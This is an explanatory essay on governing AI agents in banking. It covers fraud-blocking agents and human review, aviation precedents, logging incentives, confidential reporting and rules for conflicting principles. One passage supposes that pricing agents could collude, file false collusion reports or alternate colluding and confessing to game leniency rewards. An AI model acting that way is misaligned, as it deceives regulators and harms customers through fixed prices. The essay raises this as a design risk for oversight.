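Suppose a fraudster has persuaded a customer to transfer her savings, and the bank's monitoring agent detects the fraud. EU law requires banks to complete an instant euro payment within ten seconds. If the agent needs a person's approval to block the transfer, and approval takes three minutes, the money will be gone before anyone decides.

The bank can reverse the default by letting the agent block the payment and having a person decide whether to release it. A delay is usually easier to undo than a transfer to a fraudster. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect fraud and need time to investigate. People keep their authority because they decide in advance when the agent may block a payment and make the final decision.

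They also have to choose how many honest customers to inconvenience. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and the agent blocks 90 of those along with 0.1% of the genuine ones. It will block about 1,090 payments, of which 1,000 are genuine. If each fraud costs €5,000 and each unnecessary delay costs €20 on average, the bank prevents €450,000 of losses at a cost of €20,000. But some delays do far more harm than the average. A family could lose a house because its deposit arrived late, so the bank needs a fast way for customers to challenge a block.

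Sometimes neither choice is reversible. In July 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller who did not know this told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him while the other crew followed its system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system even when a controller contradicts it.

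This rule limits a controller's authority in an emergency, but it serves the human goal of avoiding a collision. People made the rule in advance and can change it, and pilots don't have to follow the system's instruction if doing so would be unsafe. Agents should have similar precedence over people only where tests show they make better decisions in the time available.

### Records that could lead to punishment

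If a regulator can use the bank's own logs to punish it, the bank has a reason to record less. Suppose a violation carries a €1 million fine, and the regulator can prove it 80% of the time with complete logs and 20% of the time without them. Poor logging would reduce the expected fine by €600,000. To remove that advantage, the regulator would have to fine the bank at least €600,000 for the missing logs, assuming it always noticed they were missing.

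Such a penalty can make the bank keep its logs, but it won't make employees report what the logs don't record. A loan officer may know that she approves the panel's decisions without reading them, and an engineer may have noticed that the panel almost paid out on a forged deed. They will probably keep quiet if they expect punishment.

Aviation had a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

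Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and others have been able to report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally cannot use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the regulator learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it usually waives the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no recent violations.

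A reporting system for agents could copy the separation between the body that collects reports and the body that punishes. It should protect employees who report mistakes without giving their companies immunity, because otherwise a company could avoid fines by reporting every violation. Ordinary logs should remain available to regulators and injured customers. Removing names may not hide a reporter's identity if only one bank uses a particular system. Because reports are voluntary, their number does not show how often a problem occurs.

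Competition authorities reward the first company to confess to a cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. They suggest similar rewards for agents that report collusion, but warn that agents could file false reports or take turns colluding and confessing. An agent may also have learned to keep prices high without any internal representation of collusion to report. Rewards therefore seem more useful for companies than for agents, because a company's employees can examine the pricing data and understand what they are admitting.

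Separate channels for logs and confidential reports remove part of the conflict. Lawmakers still have to decide when a mistake is too serious for protection, and each exception gives people another reason to stay silent.

### Ranking, balancing and detailed rules

A regulator could rank the principles in a fixed order. Companies would then know in advance which one prevails, but even a tiny gain for a higher principle would justify a large loss for a lower one. If traceability ranked above privacy, for example, the bank would have to store an applicant's medical history even if doing so made the trace only slightly more complete. The bank cannot adopt such a ranking itself, because voluntary principles do not override the GDPR or competition law.

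Ranking the principles also doesn't make decisions fully predictable, because people can disagree about which principle applies. In the fraud case, human primacy supports both obeying the customer's order to pay and protecting her savings, so ranking it first doesn't determine which to do.

Balancing case by case avoids these results by considering how much each side stands to lose. The Court of Justice required it for trade secrets and ruled that national law cannot fix the outcome in advance for every case. Balancing makes outcomes less predictable, because two authorities could reach different decisions about the same log. Balancing is also too slow for a payment that takes ten seconds, unless people do it beforehand and give the agent the result.

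The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed another approach in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). When two norms conflict, people can make one of them more specific by stating when, how or for whom it applies. For conflicts that recur, this produces detailed rules, which are predictable in the cases their authors foresaw:

| Conflict | Possible rule | Difficult case |
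|---|---|---|
| Logs and privacy | The title-search company keeps only the task identifier, registry number and result, for six years | A fraud comes to light in the tenth year |
| Visible prices and competition | Lenders publish current interest rates but not planned ones | Agents learn to match current rates |
| Approval and speed | An agent may delay a suspicious payment for 24 hours, and only a person may cancel it | The payment is for a house purchase that must close today |
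| Sanctions and candour | Employees who report an unintentional mistake within ten days face no penalty | An employee reports the same mistake five times |

Companies may follow the wording of a detailed rule while defeating its purpose. A lender banned from publishing planned rates could signal them by briefly changing its current rate at night.

The bank could use detailed rules for common conflicts and name someone to balance the interests in unusual ones. That person should record the reasons for each decision, so that the bank can write a new rule when the same exception keeps appearing. To measure predictability, the bank could give ten employees the same 20 cases and count the cases on which they agree. If they agreed on 19 under detailed rules but only 12 when balancing interests, managers could weigh that loss of predictability against the bad results that balancing had avoided.
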